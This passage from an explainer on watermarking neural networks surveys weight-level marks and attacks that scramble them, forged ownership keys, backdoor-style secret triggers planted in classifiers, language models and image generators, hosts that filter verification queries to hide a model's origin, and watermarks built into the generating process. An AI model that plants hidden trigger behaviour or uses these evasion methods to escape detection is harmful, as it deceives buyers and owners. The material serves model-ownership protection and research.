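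A channel order supports the owner's claim only if the owner has some reason to choose it other than that it makes the message appear. A layer with 64 channels has about 10^89 possible orders, and about 10^12 of them would match a 256-bit message by chance, even in an unmarked model.

The owner must also remove any dummy units before restoring the order. Yan and colleagues tried this by merging units whose incoming weights were proportional and deleting those whose outgoing weights then cancelled. This removed the dummies, but all nine messages remained unreadable because the defender did not know how the attacker had rescaled the weights. They concluded that recovery was possible for a defender who also had the original marked model for comparison.

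*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more thorough repair called CANON. It feeds test inputs through the suspect model and records when each unit is active and how strongly. Units that switch on together and respond in proportion are probably copies, so CANON merges them and adds up their outgoing weights. The split pair of 0.9 and −0.5 becomes a single weight of 0.4 again, and the clique of 0.7 and −0.7 sums to zero and disappears. CANON carries each correction into every later layer that uses those units. Finally, it pairs the remaining units with the most similar ones in a clean copy of the marked model.

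The researchers tested the same nine schemes on four image networks, with five versions of the attack. Every mark returned to its pre-attack score, and most repairs took well under a minute. Jiang and colleagues say their method does not require the original model, but that is true only of the cleaning. Without the clean copy for comparison, the repaired ResNet-18, one of the four networks, gave 43% to 60% agreement with Uchida's message, about the level expected by chance. Only one scheme's mark could be read reliably without the copy, with 90% to 99% agreement.

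Owners normally keep the original, so this solution is workable in many disputes. But if the suspect's weights match the owner's copy after someone undoes the shuffling and rescaling, that match is already strong evidence of copying, and the watermark's message mainly adds a link to the owner's key. The tests used only handwritten digits and fairly small networks. CANON does not carry its corrections across attention layers, which are central to most language models, so it has not yet been shown to work on those models.

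### Quantities that reordering leaves alone

Another reply is to put the mark in something that does not depend on the order of the units. Suppose the three hidden units each have one incoming weight, with values of 1, 2 and 3. Multiply each by the unit's outgoing weight and add the results:

1 × 0.4 + 2 × (−0.2) + 3 × 0.1 = 0.3

Swapping units only changes the order of the terms. Halving a unit's incoming weight and doubling its outgoing weight leaves its product the same. Cliques and splits also leave the sum unchanged, since a clique adds terms that cancel and a split divides one term into parts. In a real network these sums are the entries of a product of two weight matrices. Zeng and colleagues (2023) embedded a mark in products of this kind, as Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*. But a deep network has many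 layers, and a thief can also reorder the units in neighbouring layers, which moves the entries around. The two ends of the product must therefore stay fixed.

Tang and colleagues mark a different quantity in image networks. Like Tree-Ring, their method uses a Fourier transform, but it transforms each filter instead of the starting noise and places the mark in the values at certain frequencies. They prove that reordering the filters only reorders these values, so reading the mark still requires accounting for the new order. They also prove that multiplying a filter by a positive constant multiplies its values by the same constant. The proof does not cover dummy filters, which would add values of their own.

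### NeuralMark and forged keys

A thief may want to claim a stolen model rather than hide where it came from, and Uchida's scheme makes this easy. To read a 0 from the weights 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, the thief can pick the key row (−1, 1, −1), which gives −0.7. Repeating this for each bit produces a key that extracts any message the thief chooses from a model that nobody has altered. A thief can also try to overwrite the original mark by training a new message into the same layer. When Uchida and colleagues embedded a second 256-bit mark, it corrupted 30.9% of the first mark's bits in the layer with 576 averaged weights, but only 0.4% in one with 2,304.

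*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) addresses both threats with a scheme called NeuralMark. The owner hashes a random key matrix to get 256 bits, which nobody can predict or use to recover the matrix. These bits are the message and also determine which weights carry it. The program repeats the message along the list of weights and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. It does this four times for image networks, so about one weight in sixteen remains. It then averages neighbouring weights in groups and embeds the message with Uchida's penalty.

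To pass verification, a claimant must show that the message is the hash of the key and that the weights match at least 88.29% of the message's 256 bits, which means at least 227. Any one key a forger invents has a chance below 2^−128 of reaching that threshold. The forger can no longer choose a message and then solve for a key, because changing the key changes both the message and the selected weights.

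The hash must also select the weights. Yao and colleagues consider a scheme that hashes the key to get the message but lets the claimant choose the weights separately. A forger could use a key matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that each bit is the sign of one weight. They could then hash that matrix to get the message and pass both checks by picking a positive weight for each 1 in the message and a negative weight for each 0.

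In tests on an image classifier, a forged key matched 100% of a counterfeit message under Uchida's scheme, while counterfeits matched about 49% under NeuralMark, which is chance level. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers optimised a key against Uchida's scheme but tried only ten random messages against NeuralMark. The argument for NeuralMark's security depends more on its hash function than on this test.

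In the harder overwriting test, the attacker knew which layer held the mark and trained in a new one at up to 1,000 times the original strength. All of the NeuralMark message survived, compared with 54% under Uchida's scheme. This is probably because two owners' selections barely overlap. After four rounds, only about one in sixteen of the weights selected by one owner should also be selected by the other. Yao and colleagues could push the match below the threshold by training much faster, but this ruined the classifier.

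They also marked two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and recovered every bit of the mark. On a standard measure of similarity to human-written reference texts, the smaller model scored 69.6 with the mark and 69.4 without it, and the larger scored 67.7 with it and 68.7 without it. They tested forging and overwriting only on image classifiers.

NeuralMark does not solve the permutation problem. It is designed to resist forging, overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning. Because it selects weights by their position in a list, a thief who reorders the units will generally make it select the wrong weights. As with Uchida's scheme, the owner would have to restore the order from a saved copy before reading the mark.

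### A mark from a chaotic sequence

Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking*, describe a simpler way to mark a finished model. They generate a sequence by repeating the formula

x_(n+1) = r · x_n · (1 − x_n)

With the paper's values, an r of 3.9 and a first value of 0.5, the sequence runs 0.5, 0.975, 0.095, 0.335 and so on. A tiny change to r or the first value soon produces a completely different sequence. The owner multiplies each number by a small constant, adds it to the corresponding weight in one layer, and briefly retrains the model to restore its accuracy.

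To verify the mark, the owner extracts the sequence from the differences between two sets of weights. A genetic algorithm then searches for the values of r and x₀ that reproduce the sequence, by repeatedly mixing and altering the best candidates. In tests on handwritten digits and small colour pictures, Sangeeth and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy and could still detect the mark after fine-tuning.

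Trying many sequences and reporting the best fit makes a positive result harder to interpret, because the search will also find some resemblance in an unmarked model. Uchida's reader tests a single key that the owner fixed beforehand, so its error rate follows from the length of the message. Here, the owner would need to measure how well the best sequence usually fits unmarked models, or commit to r and x₀ in advance and test only those. The sequence also depends on the order of the weights, so swapping units scrambles it.

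### The four suspects

Weight marks work best for suspect A, the file on a public site. The company needs only the file, its own key and a note of which layer it marked. If the uploader has shuffled the units or added dummy ones, the company also needs its original model and a repair method that works on that kind of network.

Suspect B's customers see only pictures, so the company cannot check the weights for its mark through the service. Yan and colleagues describe a two-stage process in which the owner first gathers evidence by querying the suspect model, then obtains access to its internals through law enforcement. The company could use the weight mark only in the second stage, and would need other evidence to reach it.

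The competitor behind suspect C trained the model on finished pictures, so the company has little reason to expect its message in those weights. The company cannot read suspect D's weights.

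## Marks in responses to secret inputs

A company that cannot inspect suspect B's weights can still send B's service triggers, which are secret inputs that the company trained its own model to answer in a planned way. Security researchers already knew this technique as a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that it misbehaves on inputs only the attacker knows. Adi and colleagues used it to mark image classifiers in 2018.

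### A hundred abstract pictures

The trigger set contained 100 abstract images, each given a random label, such as "automobile". Adi and colleagues added two of these images to every batch of ordinary training images, so the network learned its normal task and the trigger labels together. On a standard collection of small photographs with ten labels, the marked classifier labelled 93.8% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.4% for an unmarked one. The marked classifier gave the planned label for all 100 triggers, while the unmarked one did so for seven.

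Matches alone prove little, because anyone can show a model some strange pictures, write down its labels and call the list a trigger set. The owner therefore has to fix the set in advance without revealing it. Adi and colleagues use cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes:

1. The owner seals each trigger and each label in a separate envelope and publishes the envelopes before any dispute. Nobody can see inside them, and the owner can no longer change what they contain.
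2. In a dispute, the owner opens the envelopes for a judge, who confirms that the contents are the original ones.
3. The judge checks that every label is wrong for its picture. Otherwise a thief could commit to a photograph of a cat with the label "cat", which any good classifier would match.
4. The judge shows the triggers to the suspect model and counts the matches. The claim succeeds if all but a small agreed share of the answers are as planned.

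### What three matches are worth

An unmarked classifier with ten labels will match a random label about one time in ten, so the owner needs many triggers. A generator can respond in far more ways, which makes accidental matches rarer. Suppose a company has planted ten triggers in its model, and an unmarked model would give the planned answer to each of them once in 1,000 times. The suspect gives three of the ten planned answers. There are 120 ways to pick three triggers out of ten, so the probability of at least three matches by chance is about

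120 × 0.001³ = 0.00000012

or 1 in 8 million. The claim can therefore succeed even if seven of the ten triggers no longer work.

The calculation is valid only if the company counts every trigger it tried. If it had prepared 1,000 triggers and mentioned only the three that matched, the result would be weak evidence, since an unmarked model would produce three or more matches about 8% of the time. The calculation also treats the triggers as independent. The figure of one in 1,000 needs a basis too, such as tests on a range of unmarked models.

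### Planted answers in language models

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to plant such answers in text generators, which makes the method a watermark despite its name. Each of the ten triggers was a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random pieces of the model's vocabulary, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The planned answer was always ハリネズミ, the Japanese word for hedgehog. To stop the model from producing nonsense on other inputs, the researchers added five ordinary instructions for each trigger, bringing the training set to at most 60 examples. Marking a 13-billion-parameter model took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

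The researchers marked eleven models and fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions or conversations, as a customer might. When they had planted the mark by training all the weights on these jumbled triggers, ten of the eleven models gave only 32% to 44% of the planned answers afterwards. They then tried two improvements:

- The first trains only the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, together with a small extra module that the owner keeps secret. To check a suspect, the owner combines the suspect's table with the secret module and the rest of the original model. All eleven models then gave every planned answer, but this test needs the suspect's weights.
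- The second works through queries alone. It puts the jumble into a natural-looking dialogue in which a user asks for help decrypting a message, and it trains the model only on the answer. Eleven of twelve fine-tuned copies gave every planned answer, and the twelfth gave 75%.

The second version sometimes responded to the wrong inputs. In two of the twelve copies, text that merely resembled a trigger produced the planned answer 20% and 36% of the time, which makes the mark easier for an outsider to discover. Using the same answer for every trigger is another weakness, because an unmarked model that tended to reply "hedgehog" to scrambled text would match several triggers at once, and the figure of 1 in 8 million would no longer apply. A different answer for each trigger would reduce this risk.

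### A message in correct answers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EditMark*, hide a message in answers that are correct. They ask the model for several whole numbers that satisfy an inequality, and use the choice and order of the numbers to encode bits. Suppose the solutions are 1, 2 and 3, and the question asks for any two of them. There are six possible answers, which is enough for two bits:

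- "1, 2" means 00
- "1, 3" means 01
- "2, 1" means 10
- "2, 3" means 11

The answers "3, 1" and "3, 2" remain unused. If a question has n solutions and the model is asked for m of them, there are n!/(n − m)! possible answers. Li and colleagues usually ask for five out of 89, which gives about 4.98 billion possible answers, slightly more than 2³². One question can therefore carry 32 bits, and four can carry 128. The key is a secret number from which the owner's program generates the questions.

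If the owner draws the 32-bit message at random, an unmarked model has a probability of about two in ten billion of matching it exactly. A model asked for random numbers will produce some more often than others, but this does not change the probability.

Li and colleagues plant the answers by adapting model editing, a technique for updating single facts in a language model without retraining it. The technique calculates a small change to the weights of one layer that makes a particular question produce a particular answer while disturbing other knowledge as little as possible. They repeat the calculation until the change is accurate enough, and add random noise so that the answer will survive later changes to the weights. Embedding 32 bits took less than 20 seconds, compared with almost two hours on average for an earlier method that used fine-tuning. In all five language models tested, every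 question used for a 128-bit message produced the planned answer, and scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

After three rounds of fine-tuning on 2,000 texts, four of the five models still gave the planned answer to over 90% of the questions. Rounding the weights to eight bits had no effect, but rounding to four bits damaged some answers. But when an attacker who knew how the mark worked wrote a new message into the same layer using similar questions, only 3% to 40% of the old answers survived. Li and colleagues acknowledge that strong attacks of this kind can remove the mark.

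### Separating the mark from the subject of a picture

The simplest trigger for an image generator is a secret prompt that produces a fixed picture. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested such a mark and found that the picture became unrecognisable after about 800 steps of fine-tuning on cartoon images. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to the content of prompts, and the mark was part of that response. Their own method, *SleeperMark*, instead links the mark to a rare string of symbols that can go in front of any prompt. The picture carries a hidden 48-bit message only when the prompt starts with that string.

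Training has two stages. In the first, Wang and colleagues train two small networks together. One turns the message into a faint pattern, and the other reads the message from a picture that contains the pattern. In the second stage, they fine-tune the image generator on ordinary prompts and on the same prompts with the trigger, with two targets:

- with the trigger, the new picture should equal the original model's picture plus the pattern;
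- without the trigger, the new picture should equal the original model's picture.

The pattern stays the same whether the prompt describes a rabbit or a street, so the model learns to associate it with the trigger alone. The training mainly affects the late steps of generation, when the model can already estimate the finished picture accurately.

On Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, the reader recovered 99.2% of the bits. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for a false-positive rate of one in a million, which requires at least 41 of the 48 bits to match if an unmarked picture matches each bit half the time. Before any fine-tuning, 99.9% of the triggered pictures passed. After 2,000 steps of training on a cartoon style, between 98% and 99% still did. The pass rate was 93% after the model was trained to draw particular subjects, and 95.5% after 20,000 steps of training to follow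 an additional kind of input, such as a sketch. In the same three tests, the fixed-picture mark passed 0%, 21% and 0% of the time. Picture quality fell slightly, as a standard measure of distance from real pictures rose from 16.2 to 16.7.

### Longer messages and a mark for each customer

Early trigger sets could only show whether a mark was present. *BlackMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) uses a trigger set to encode a message by dividing a classifier's labels into two groups, one for 0 and the other for 1. The model's labels for a series of secret pictures then represent the bits of the message.

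Long messages are hard to recover because every bit has to be right. Channel coding adds extra bits that let the reader correct mistakes. The simplest code repeats each bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each reading is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the vote is right 99.7% of the time. The chance of recovering a whole 128-bit message rises from 2% to 71%, but the model has to hold 384 bits.

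More efficient codes need fewer spare bits. For language models, *SEAL* (2025) proposes turning 64 message bits into 128 coded bits, to correct the few errors that rounding or merging might cause. One response may still not have room for all the coded bits. *High payload robust watermarking of generative models with multiple triggers* (Fei and colleagues, 2025) splits the coded bits into chunks and gives each chunk its own trigger input. The owner sends all the triggers, joins the chunks and corrects the errors. The paper uses polar codes, a powerful modern type of error-correcting code, and tests the method on StyleGAN, a family of image generators.

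Tracing a leak to one customer requires a different message in each copy, but retraining the model for every customer would be expensive. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one set of parts and assembles every copy from them. The parts form a small add-on module with one branch for each bit of the signature, and each branch is trained in a marked and a clean version. Only the marked version gives a planned answer to that branch's trigger. For a customer with the signature 101, the program installs the marked version of the first and third branches and the clean version of the second. Assembling a new copy takes about four milliseconds.

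To read a signature, the owner sends all the triggers and records a 1 for each planned answer and a 0 for each ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues tested signatures of up to 28 bits, enough for more than 268 million customers, on models that classify images, generate images or write text, and identified the right customer every time. But if a company assigned that many signatures, a single wrong bit would point to an innocent customer. It would be safer to assign only signatures that differ from one another in several bits, which is another use of channel coding.

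To stop customers from deleting the add-on, Zhang and colleagues add random numbers to the main model's weights and subtract the same numbers in the add-on, so the model works only when both are present. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 1% without the add-on. Swapping add-ons between two customers' copies also severely damaged performance, because each copy has its own random numbers.

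### A trigger shown in a dispute

To convince a judge, the owner has to show the triggers and their planned answers. Anyone who sees them can train the model to answer differently, so a trigger can normally serve as evidence only once. This matters less in a closed court with a judge both sides trust. For other cases, Adi and colleagues suggest planting several trigger sets and revealing a different one each time. Every additional set takes up capacity in the model and can eventually harm its accuracy, which limits the number of disputes. In the example with ten triggers, the company could reveal three per dispute. If all three matched, the probability of a coincidence would be one in a billion, but the triggers would last for only three disputes.

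This works only if the revealed triggers do not give away the others. The abstract images and their labels are random, so seeing some does not help anyone guess the rest. The hedgehog triggers all contain the same word, and seeing one would be enough for a thief to start looking for similar inputs. *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019) distinguishes such finite sets from trigger patterns, which can turn any ordinary input into a trigger. A small set gives weaker proof of ownership than a pattern, which provides unlimited test inputs. But a pattern is easier to disable once revealed, since a thief who learns *SleeperMark*'s string of symbols can block it in every prompt.

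Adi and colleagues also sketch a solution that allows any number of disputes. The owner gives a zero-knowledge proof that the suspect model returns the planned answers to the triggers in the sealed envelopes. This cryptographic procedure convinces a checker that the statement is true without revealing anything else. The checker needs access to the model itself, so the method suits a file of weights better than a service that receives every query unencrypted.

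### A host that does not cooperate

The operator of a suspect service can see every request and change every response, so it can refuse odd inputs or suppress unexpected answers even if the watermark in the model is intact. In 2021, *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* argued that the trigger methods of the time did not let owners prove ownership.

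*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten schemes for language models against a hostile host. Eight plant a mark and two look for natural quirks. The host knew how each scheme worked but not the secret triggers, and it had no other model of the same quality. It avoided detection on every verification query for eight of the ten schemes, including Instructional Fingerprinting, and on 94% of queries for a ninth. The figure was 65% for the tenth, which looks for a statistical signal across a whole answer instead of a memorised phrase. The service remained almost as useful to ordinary customers.

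These results are a serious problem for planted phrases, but they do not show that every trigger fails. Nasery and colleagues tested chat models, not models that use tools or reason at length before answering. They recommend triggers that look like normal requests and planned answers that do not stand out in the model's probabilities. The check should not depend on exact repetition, and finding one trigger should not reveal the others.

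Existing methods follow some of this advice. *EditMark*'s questions and answers read about as naturally as ordinary text by a standard measure, and the answers are correct, so a filter for nonsense would miss them. However, the message depends on the exact order of the numbers, so a service that sorted them would scramble it. *ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes triggers for image classifiers by removing fine detail from normal photographs, much as JPEG compression does, and a person would hardly notice the change. Because an ordinary compressed photograph could also set off the mark, *ComMark* also trains the model on pictures that have gone through ten common kinds of processing.

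A trigger is hard to make both durable and inconspicuous. Wang and colleagues chose a rare string partly because later training is less likely to overwrite it, but a host can also notice a rare string more easily. So if a service fails to give the planned answers, the owner cannot conclude that the model is unrelated. A set of matches is much harder for the host to explain away.

### Selling a model with a backdoor

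A customer might reasonably object to buying a model with hidden behaviour. The answers in these schemes are harmless in themselves: a Japanese word, a faint pattern, a correct list of numbers. But the customer has only the seller's word that there are no other triggers, and the seller cannot list the real ones without making them useless as secret marks. *EditMark* weakens the objection by planting only correct answers. Marks made of deliberate errors would be harder to defend in a medical or safety system.

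Tools that search models for malicious backdoors may also find watermarks. Zhang and colleagues ran one such tool, Neural Cleanse, on a watermarked image classifier, and the triggers it reconstructed had almost nothing in common with the real ones. This protects the watermark, but it also suggests the tool could miss a harmful backdoor planted in the same way.

### Fine-tuning

Further training can erase a model's planned answers to the secret inputs, intentionally or not. Adi and colleagues tested this with attackers who had as much data and training time as the owner. Marks from the original training mostly survived, but those added to a finished classifier faded badly when the attacker replaced its last layer and retrained the whole network. Owners of large models may still prefer to add the mark at the end, because they cannot afford to train again from the beginning.

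The later methods address this in different ways. Instructional Fingerprinting trains the model to respond to a longer and more distinctive input, *EditMark* adds noise to help the mark survive small changes in the weights, and *SleeperMark* keeps the mark separate from the subjects that fine-tuning changes. These tests used the kind of fine-tuning an ordinary customer might do, which is milder than a targeted attack such as the overwriting that erased most of *EditMark*'s answers.

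### The four suspects

Triggers suit suspect B, the paid service, because the company can use them without B's weights. It can put *SleeperMark*'s trigger in front of ordinary prompts and read the message from the pictures. If enough bits match, it has evidence to support a request for access to the weights. Queries have already helped to settle one public case. According to Nasery and colleagues, Llama3-V's developers withdrew it after critics compared its responses with those of the model it came from.

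The company can use the same triggers on suspect A's file. It runs the model on its own computers, so no host can filter the inputs or responses. It can also use versions of the test that need the weights, such as the one with the secret module.

The evidence is weaker for suspect C, because a student trained on ordinary outputs usually gets no examples of the triggers, so its training doesn't teach it the planned answers. Yang and colleagues found exceptions among image classifiers. In a test with ten labels, students trained only on the source's final labels gave the planned label for 85% of *ComMark*'s triggers, but for only 11% of abstract images like those of Adi and colleagues, which is about chance. In both cases, though, the students were poor copies that classified fewer than half of ordinary pictures correctly.

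Triggers are no use for suspect D. The company has no model to query, and people normally make pictures with ordinary prompts, which leave no mark.

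## Marks in the generating process itself

A dynamics-level watermark changes the steps by which a model turns noise into any picture or sound, whereas a trigger-based mark teaches the model a separate response to secret inputs. The owner trains the model to take slightly different steps and later looks for the mark in them. The finished output should be almost the same as it would have been without the mark.

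### Following a velocity field

A flow-matching model follows dx/dt = v(x, t) from noise x₀ to a picture x₁. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises, which is the average over many blends x_t of

‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

The network's best answer is the average of x₁ − x₀ over all the pairs that could have produced the blend.

A picture with a single pixel makes this concrete. Suppose the pixel is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise follows a standard normal distribution, and the value halfway through is 0.25. Either the picture is +1 and the noise was −0.5, or the picture is −1 and the noise was 1.5. Noise near −0.5 is more common, which gives the first explanation a probability of 73%. The two straight lines have velocities of 1.5 and −2.5, so the network should answer

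0.73 × 1.5 + 0.27 × (−2.5) = 0.42

The value moves up, which makes +1 more likely still, and by time 1 it has arrived there.

A model that generates pictures by following a velocity field adds no randomness after the start, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. The original diffusion models add fresh noise at every step. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, explains that a suitable velocity field produces the same distribution of half-formed pictures at every moment without the added noise. Ideas for watermarking one kind of model can therefore often carry over to the other.

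Many velocity fields turn the same noise into the same pictures along different paths, and only the end of each path matters to the user. A dynamics-level watermark uses this freedom to choose the path, much as a weight-level watermark uses the freedom to choose among weights that work equally well.

### A second process beside the normal one

The first attempts to mark the process concerned diffusion models. At each step, such a model estimates the noise in a half-formed picture, and the sampling program removes some of it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process*, train one network to do this for two kinds of material. It learns ordinary pictures in the usual way. It also learns a hidden picture, such as an apple icon, but only in the presence of a secret trigger image b. For the hidden picture, the network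 receives

γ · (noisy icon) + (1 − γ) · b

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and it learns to estimate the icon's noise from this mixture.

To read the mark, the owner starts from fresh noise and mixes in the trigger before every call to the network. These steps then produce a picture of an apple. Without the trigger, the same network makes its ordinary pictures.

In tests on small colour pictures, the apple image recovered from the watermarked model scored 0.998 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while the output of an unmarked model scored 0.029. With the watermark, the standard measure of distance from real pictures rose from 5.49 to 5.74. To recover the image, the owner must control the network's input at every step, so Peng and colleagues assume the owner has complete access to the suspect model.

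Chen, Vice and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Watermarks in Images Generated by Diffusion Models*, applied the same process to Stable Diffusion, with a QR code as the hidden picture. The extracted code still scanned correctly, so the mark can carry a message, unlike a picture of an apple, which can only be present or absent.

This design is halfway between a trigger-based and a dynamics-level watermark. The watermark appears only with a secret input, but that input acts on every step of a second generating process instead of producing one predetermined answer.

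### A pattern that comes and goes

In *Embedding Watermarks in Diffusion Process for Model Intellectual Property Protection*, Yang, Peng and Jia (2024) changed the training examples so that a faint shape, such as a cross in the bottom right corner, appears in the partly generated image at a chosen step and disappears by the last step. Every ordinary generation passes through the chosen step, so the watermark needs no trigger.

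To find the shape, the owner starts 100 generations, stops them at the chosen step and averages the half-formed pictures. The noise and subjects differ, so they blur together, while the cross stays in the same place. A program then compares the outlines in the average with the expected shape.

The choice of step affects picture quality. On small pictures of clothing, placing the mark halfway through the process raised the distance between generated and real pictures from 7.59 to 26.53. A control model with the same altered training schedule but no mark scored 20.95, so the schedule caused most of the increase. When Yang and colleagues moved the mark closer to the noisy end, the distance fell to 5.03, lower than the ordinary model's 7.59.

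The cross has no secret key, so anyone who has the weights and knows the method can reveal it by averaging some intermediate pictures. Yang and colleagues say an owner could add encryption. The owner also can't calculate in advance the false-positive rate of matching outlines. A commercial service returns only finished pictures, so in practice the owner needs the weights to see the intermediate ones.

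The path from noise to picture can also identify an unmarked model. *Lossless Copyright Protection via Intrinsic Model Fingerprinting* (2026) describes TrajPrint, a method that searches for a starting noise that the source model turns into a picture containing a known message. Another model should take a different path from the same noise, leaving the message unreadable. TrajPrint is a fingerprint rather than a watermark because the owner never changes the model.

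### A keyed push

Wang's watermark for flow-matching models has a secret key, a message of many bits and an error rate that follows from the message's length. It adds a small push to the velocity:

ε · sin(2πt) · P·c_m

P is the secret key. For a 32-bit message, it can hold 32 directions at right angles to one another. In a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture, each direction is a list of 3,072 numbers, each the amount by which to raise or lower one value.

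The codeword c_m represents the message with one entry per bit, +1/√32 for a 1 and −1/√32 for a 0. The product P·c_m therefore adds the scaled secret direction for each 1 and subtracts it for each 0, giving a combined direction of length 1.

The sine is the carrier, a radio term for a regular wave that carries a signal. It rises from 0 to 1 in the first quarter of the process, returns to 0 halfway, falls to −1 at three quarters and ends at 0. The push therefore moves the half-formed picture one way and then back.

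The main tests use a strength ε of about 1.5. That push is spread over 3,072 numbers, so even at its peak it typically changes the velocity of each by only about 0.03, compared with typical velocities of around 1. Averaged over the whole process, the signal was 1.8% as large as the clean velocity.

For five-bit messages, Wang also tried giving each of the 32 possible messages its own direction. A 32-bit message has more than four billion possible values, too many for each to have a direction at right angles to all the others, because 3,072 numbers allow only 3,072 such directions. Wang recovered messages of up to 20 bits by using random directions that are only roughly at right angles. However, the correct message's lead over the closest alternative shrank from 0.478 at five bits to 0.197 at 20 bits, where the reader had to compare about a million candidates. With one sign per bit, the reader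 can decide each bit separately.

### Training the push in

The owner could add the push to the usual training target, x₁ − x₀, and train as normal. When Wang did this to an already trained image model, the network learned a push with a strength of 0.04 instead of 1.5. Training averages the error over all 3,072 numbers, and the push lies within 32 directions, so leaving it out raises the average error very little.

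A second penalty, for errors in the secret directions alone, raised the learned strength to 1.42. Wang then replaced the target x₁ − x₀ with the clean model's own velocity. The marked model now had to imitate

u(x, t) + ε · sin(2πt) · P·c_m

where u is the clean velocity. This removed the random variation between pairs of noise and picture. The learned strength reached 1.47, and the change to the finished pictures fell by a factor of 14. The owner therefore needs a clean model first, and adds the mark in a further 1,000 training steps or so.

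### Reading the message

The verifier does not need to generate any pictures. Reading the message takes four steps:

1. Choose many half-formed pictures and times, and ask the suspect model for its velocity at each.
2. Multiply each velocity by sin(2πt), using the time of that query.
3. Measure how far the result points along each secret direction, which gives one number per bit.
4. Average these numbers over all the queries. A positive average means 1 and a negative one means 0.

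For example, suppose the clean velocity along one secret direction is 0.8 at both t = 1/4 and t = 3/4, and the mark adds 0.1 at the first time and subtracts 0.1 at the second. The verifier queries the model at both times and receives 0.9 and 0.7. Multiplying these by the sine, which is 1 at the first time and −1 at the second, gives 0.9 and −0.7. Their average is 0.1, the size of the mark, because the clean 0.8 cancels.

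Real clean velocities vary from query to query, so the cancellation works only on average and takes many queries. It can also be incomplete, because a clean model's velocity may happen to rise and fall with the sine along one of the secret directions. If this tendency opposes the bit and is larger than the mark, more queries only make the wrong reading more consistent. For Stable Audio, a music generator, Wang measured such tendencies with 4,096 queries and adjusted the training target to offset them.

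### How message length affects recovery

These steps give a formula for the chance of reading the whole message. After N queries, the average for each bit consists of a signal of size εκ/√L and random noise with a standard deviation of σ/√N. Here L is the number of bits, σ measures how much the background velocity varies between queries, and κ is the average of the squared sine, which is 1/2. The signal is divided by √L because the bits share a push of fixed strength.

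A bit is right if the noise does not reverse its sign. If every bit has the same signal and the errors are independent, the chance of reading all of them correctly is

[Φ(εκ√N / (σ√L))]^L

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose εκ√N/σ is 16:

| Message length | Chance that one bit is right | Chance that the whole message is right |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 99.8% | 93% |
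| 64 bits | 97.7% | 23% |
| 128 bits | 92.1% | 0.003% |

A longer watermark is harder to recover because each bit is weaker and more bits have to be right. Quadrupling the queries would double the 16 in the formula, raising the predicted recovery at 128 bits to about 74%.

Wang measured recovery rates of 93.5% at 64 bits, 16.0% at 96 and 1.0% at 128. These rates do not have to match the table, because the value of 16 is only an illustration, but no single value fits all three. A value of about 24.6 fits the result at 64 bits but would give 56% at 96 bits and 15% at 128, both much higher than the measured rates.

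The formula treats all errors as random noise that more queries can average out. Wang found that more queries helped at 64 bits, but in longer messages some bits settled on the wrong sign. The network had not learned those bits well enough to overcome the background. Training had also changed the velocity in unintended ways. In the 128-bit models, the total change was 12% of the clean velocity's size, while the intended signal accounted for only 1.9%. Longer messages would therefore need more queries and either more accurate training or an error-correcting code.

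Wang also proves a limit on how much information the averages can contain if the noise is normally distributed. Doubling the number of queries raises this limit by at most half a bit per secret direction, and the verifier can never learn more than the message contains.

### Pictures and music

Wang tested 32-bit messages on eight combinations of generator and material, with five messages each and at least 20 readings per message. Every reading recovered the complete message. The last column of the table shows the marked model's distance from real data divided by the unmarked model's, so a value above 1 means slightly worse quality.

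| Generator | Material | Distance, marked ÷ unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Small basic network | Handwritten digits | 1.041 |
| Image network (U-Net) | Handwritten digits | 1.014 |
| Image network (U-Net) | Small colour pictures | 1.032 |
| Image network (U-Net) | Faces | 1.036 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Large pictures | 0.992 |
| Small basic network | Music | 1.003 |
| Transformer | Music | 0.999 |
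| Stable Audio 3 Small | Music | 0.933 |

The differences are small, and values below 1 probably do not mean that a watermark improves a generator. Each quality score for the 32-bit marks comes from only 500 pictures or clips. Wang also trained the mark into each of the two large generators with a single prompt, "a photo of a cat" for Stable Diffusion and "An instrumental music recording" for Stable Audio. How well the mark works with other prompts is still unknown.

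Most readings used 4,096 queries, though readings on Stable Diffusion used 256, and 32 queries were enough for one five-bit model. Each query is one call to the network, while generating one picture in 100 steps takes 100 calls. A reading with 4,096 queries therefore takes about as much computation as generating 41 pictures.

The false-positive test with 10,000 keys used the small network for handwritten digits and 4,096 new queries per key, and its results agreed with the predicted rates. Those rates hold whatever tendencies the unmarked model has, because a random secret direction is exactly as likely as its opposite. But once the owner has fixed a key, those tendencies will usually produce the same reading every time, so repeating the test with that key does not provide independent evidence.

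### How much the outputs change

The abstract of the first version, from May 2026, described a push "designed to leave the generated distribution unchanged". The revised version instead limits and measures the change to that distribution.

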